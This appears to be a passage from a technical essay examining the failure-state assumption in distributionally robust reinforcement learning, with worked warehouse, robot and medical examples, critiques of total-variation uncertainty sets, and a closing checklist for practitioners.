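A firm that starts with no stock and orders 4 units a month pays 2 a month. Suppose demand jumps to 10 in the third month of a year and then returns to normal. The firm then owes 6 units, one more than the threshold. In reality it would pay 26 that month, order 10 units the next month to clear the backlog, and go back to paying 2. Its costs from the third month to the twelfth would total 44, but in the model they total 720 because the firm can never leave the failure state.

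The model therefore discards both the size of the backlog and everything the firm could do about it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish between the paths a warehouse might take after crossing the threshold. They justify the cutoff by citing storage limits, service requirements and contracts. If a contract lets the only customer leave once six units are overdue, the emergency state is realistic. Otherwise, the trained policy is arbitrary when a manager most needs advice, because every order quantity has the same value in the emergency state.

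The model also changes which shifts the firm prepares for. Lu and colleagues start from demand distributions within distance ρ of the one in training. They prove that such a shift moves the probabilities of the next stock level by at most ρ, and then allow every change up to that size. This larger set, which they describe as conservative, includes events that no demand could cause. For example, a firm with 10 units in stock cannot owe 6 at the end of the month if demand is at most 10, but the adversary can still send it to the emergency state with probability ρ.

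This takes away a reason to hold spare stock. Consider the last month of the plan, with no stock at the start and a radius of 0.1:

| Order | Cost if demand is 4 | Cost if demand is 10 | Worst case over demand shifts | Worst case in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 2 | 72 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 units | 3 | 22 | 4.9 | 9.9 |

One spare unit keeps the backlog at the threshold even if demand reaches 10, which nearly halves the worst-case cost of a real demand shift. In the model, the adversary causes an emergency with probability 0.1 whether or not there is a spare unit, so the unit only adds cost. It would be worth its cost in the model only if high demand already occurred in training. The robust value is still a valid lower bound on performance, but the policy that maximises it can be a poor defence against the shifts that motivated the model.

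For this warehouse, the bound of Lu and colleagues is about 216,000/ε² simulated years, ignoring constants and logarithms. One unit of reward corresponds to 72 units of cost, so coming within 3.6 units of the best worst-case cost requires an ε of 0.05. The bound is then about 86 million simulated years.

Many firms would not need to explore. If demand does not depend on the stock level or the order, a month's sales are equally informative about every stock level. The firm also knows how stock changes for any given demand, including demand it has never seen. It can then calculate the worst case without visiting the bad states, so it does not need a failure state. Exploration matters in the more general version that Lu and colleagues analyse, where demand may depend on both stock and orders.

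### Failures that are not final

A delivery robot that tips over may be able to right itself, and a crashed server usually restarts. Whether such a state meets the weaker condition can depend on how the engineer divides time and describes the state. A fallen robot has a robust value of zero if its chance of getting up at each step is at most the radius, whatever action it takes. But if the state records the robot's posture, getting up is a sequence of movements that each succeed almost every time. The adversary can then only slow the robot down, and the robot's choice of movements matters.

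Liu and Xu also count a cancer that advances as a failure state. This is harder to justify than counting death as one, because doctors still have treatments to choose from. Suppose one treatment delays the advance for five months and the patient then lives three more, while another delays it for only four months but leaves better options, so the patient then lives six more. If the reward is 1 for each month before the cancer advances and 0 afterwards, the first treatment has the higher total reward, 5 compared with 4. If every month of life counts, the second has the higher total, 10 compared with 8.

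Other systems keep running after a fault. A factory that loses one of its two machines still produces goods, and its manager has to decide which orders to fill. Half-Cheetah, one of the benchmarks that Panaganti and colleagues used, has no end state in its standard version, so the episode continues even if the runner lands on its back. Its reward, which is speed minus a penalty for effort, can also be negative. RFQI still beat the non-robust method in some of the Half-Cheetah tests, so it can help where the assumption fails, but its guarantee does not apply there.

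The algorithm does not detect when an engineer has wrongly assumed a failure state. In the hard two-state task, both of OPROVI-TV's estimates would approach 2.44, so learning would appear complete. But the best robust value is 2.58, and the agent may have settled on a policy worth 2.46.

As long as rewards are never negative, the policy will still earn at least 2.44 on average under any dynamics in the uncertainty set. No state is then worth less than zero, so assuming a worst state worth zero can only make the estimate too low. The engineer loses only the assurance that no other policy would do much better.

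### Gradual changes

Panaganti and colleagues list friction, mass, sensor noise and action delays among the ways a real robot differs from its simulator. These differences usually alter every movement slightly. In the worst case with a failure state, by contrast, most steps go as in training, but occasionally the robot loses all future reward.

Total variation distance also measures gradual changes badly, because it counts how much probability moves but ignores how far. Suppose a robot's speed after one step is 1.00 metres per second in the simulator and 0.98 on a slightly rougher floor. If neither outcome is random, the two distributions do not overlap and their distance is 1, the same as if the robot had exploded. With random variation in the speed, the distance depends on the size of that variation:

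| Standard deviation of the speed | Distance between the two floors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 |

The standard Hopper simulation is deterministic, so a change in joint stiffness falls outside every uncertainty set with a radius below 1. RFQI got more than twice the reward of the ordinary method on a Hopper with stiffer joints, but the robustness guarantee cannot explain this result. The policy may have become more cautious in a way that happened to help.

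Describing states more coarsely reduces the problem. If the agent rounds speeds to the nearest 0.1, the two floors look the same. The Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the outcomes are, would also treat the rougher floor as a small change. But moving probability to a remote failure state then counts as a larger change than moving it to a nearby state, so the argument that the worst case always leads to failure no longer works.

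### Whether anyone can justify the assumption in advance

Ghosh and colleagues object that assumptions like this one are "impractical or hard to justify" when the deployment dynamics are unknown. Nobody can guarantee that an unknown environment has the structure the assumption requires.

However, the version of the assumption that Lu and colleagues use concerns only the rewards and the training dynamics, which engineers usually write themselves. For instance, Naik and colleagues trained a walking robot in a simulator that ended each attempt when the robot fell. Ending an attempt is equivalent to moving the agent to a state where it receives no more reward. As long as no reward is negative, the designer can therefore satisfy the assumption without knowing anything about deployment.

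This answers the objection for the theorem but not for the real robot. If the robot can get up, the simulator's rule removes the problem of getting up only from training, which is much the same as adding an artificial failure state. The uncertainty set, under which the robot may break down suddenly from any state however carefully it behaves, is harder to justify.

Ghosh, Atia and Wang also rely on the failure-state assumption for their total variation distance guarantee in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*.

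### How much pessimism the assumption builds in

With a failure state, the adversary can end all further earnings with probability ρ at every step. For a radius of 0.05 and an episode of 50 steps, the agent's chance of getting through all 50 is at most

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077,

or about 8%. An agent that would earn 1 at every step in training has a robust value of only 18.5 instead of 50.

The policy therefore favours early rewards. Suppose an agent has 50 steps and can either earn 0.5 at every step or spend 20 steps preparing and then earn 1 at each of the remaining 30. Preparing earns more in the training environment (30 compared with 25) but less in the worst case (5.6 compared with 9.2). A warehouse robot trained this way might never stop to recharge, even if recharging would increase its total reward under every realistic change in conditions.

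The radius applies per step, so its meaning depends on how long a step lasts. If a robot makes 50 decisions a second, a radius of 0.05 means that in the worst case it survives for 20 steps on average, or 0.4 seconds. The same radius might be reasonable for a drone if each step is a whole flight.

A smaller radius weakens protection against everything else. Suppose a robot stumbles at 10% of steps in training and the engineer wants to allow for 15%. This requires a radius of 0.05, even if the robot usually recovers from a stumble. But an adversary with this radius can also break the robot permanently with probability 0.05 at every step. To keep the total risk of permanent breakdown over 50 steps at 10%, the engineer would need a radius of about 0.002, which allows stumbling to rise only to 10.2%.

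Liu and Xu's linear model offers a partial remedy, because their bound still holds when the radius differs between steps and between factors. An engineer who expects changes only on slippery ground could set the radius to zero for firm ground, but this works only if the engineer knows where the changes will occur.

Pessimism of this kind can even make an agent less careful. For example, an agent might have two policies for a 20-step task. The fast one earns a reward of 1 per step but has a 2% chance of ending in the failure state after each step. The slow one earns 0.85 per step and never fails in training.

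| Radius | Fast policy | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.6 | 17.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 7.5 |

The ordinary agent chooses the slow policy, while the robust agent chooses the fast one, which fails in a third of all training episodes. The adversary adds the same 10% risk per step to both policies, so caution does not reduce that added risk. The adversary also makes future rewards worth less, so the agent loses less by failing. As with the warehouse's spare stock, a precaution that would help in reality seems wasteful when the agent plans for the worst case.

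### Efficient learning and safe training

The guarantees limit how much training an agent needs, but not how often it fails during training. Robust regret does not count those failures separately. In the earlier example with 20 steps, 50 states, 4 actions and a radius of 0.1, the regret bound after a million episodes is about 890,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. No robust value in that task exceeds 8.8, so the bound would allow about 100,000 episodes with policies whose robust value is zero.

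Optimism adds to the danger because it leads OPROVI-TV to try unfamiliar actions before it has any data showing that one of them will break the robot. In the example task, one part of its bonus keeps an action's estimate at the cap of 10 until the agent has tried that action at least 2,000 times in the same state at the same step. Once the estimates for the safe actions have fallen below the cap, the agent will keep choosing the dangerous action until that action's estimate falls too. Practical versions use far smaller bonuses, but they still have to try dangerous actions to learn their effects.

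In a simulator, these failures use up only computing time, but they may be unacceptable on a real robot, in a hospital or in a warehouse with real customers.

Research on safe exploration treats failures during training as a problem in themselves. One approach ends the episode as soon as the agent enters an unsafe state, which turns the task into an early-terminated Markov decision process. This closely resembles a task with a failure state, since the agent earns nothing after the episode ends. Early termination limits the agent to one violation per episode, and a supervisor can stop a real robot before it does further damage. But the agent may still have to enter unsafe states to learn where they are, and it will risk entering them again if the rewards are high enough.

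Another approach limits failures directly. The agent maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected number of failures per episode below a set limit, such as 0.01. A limit of 0.05 would rule out the fast policy in the example above, however high its reward. If every policy the agent uses during training respects a limit of 0.01, then 10,000 training episodes will produce at most 100 failures on average. To respect the limit from the first episode, the agent needs some prior knowledge, such as a policy already known to be safe. Some methods meet the limit only by the end of training.

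Limiting failures during training does not protect a policy against a change in dynamics. A policy that fails in 1% of episodes on a dry floor may fail in half of them on a wet one. An engineer who must train on real equipment and expects conditions to change needs both a limit on training failures and robustness to changed dynamics, and OPROVI-TV provides only the robustness.

### Questions for practitioners

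An engineer who is considering the assumption can check most of it before training begins:

1. If the simulator starts in the supposed failure state, do different policies ever earn different amounts? A single difference means that decisions still matter there.
2. Can any reward be negative? If so, failing may not be the worst outcome.
3. What will people do with the real system after such a failure? If they will repair it and carry on, the simulator should include what happens next.
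4. Could the real system fail suddenly even when the agent is being careful? If precautions would help, the worst case undervalues them.
5. What is (1 − ρ)ᴴ for the chosen radius and step length? If it is close to zero, the agent will largely ignore the later part of the task.
6. Will conditions at deployment make some outcomes more common, or will they alter every outcome slightly? Total variation distance suits only the former.
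7. What would several thousand failures during training cost?
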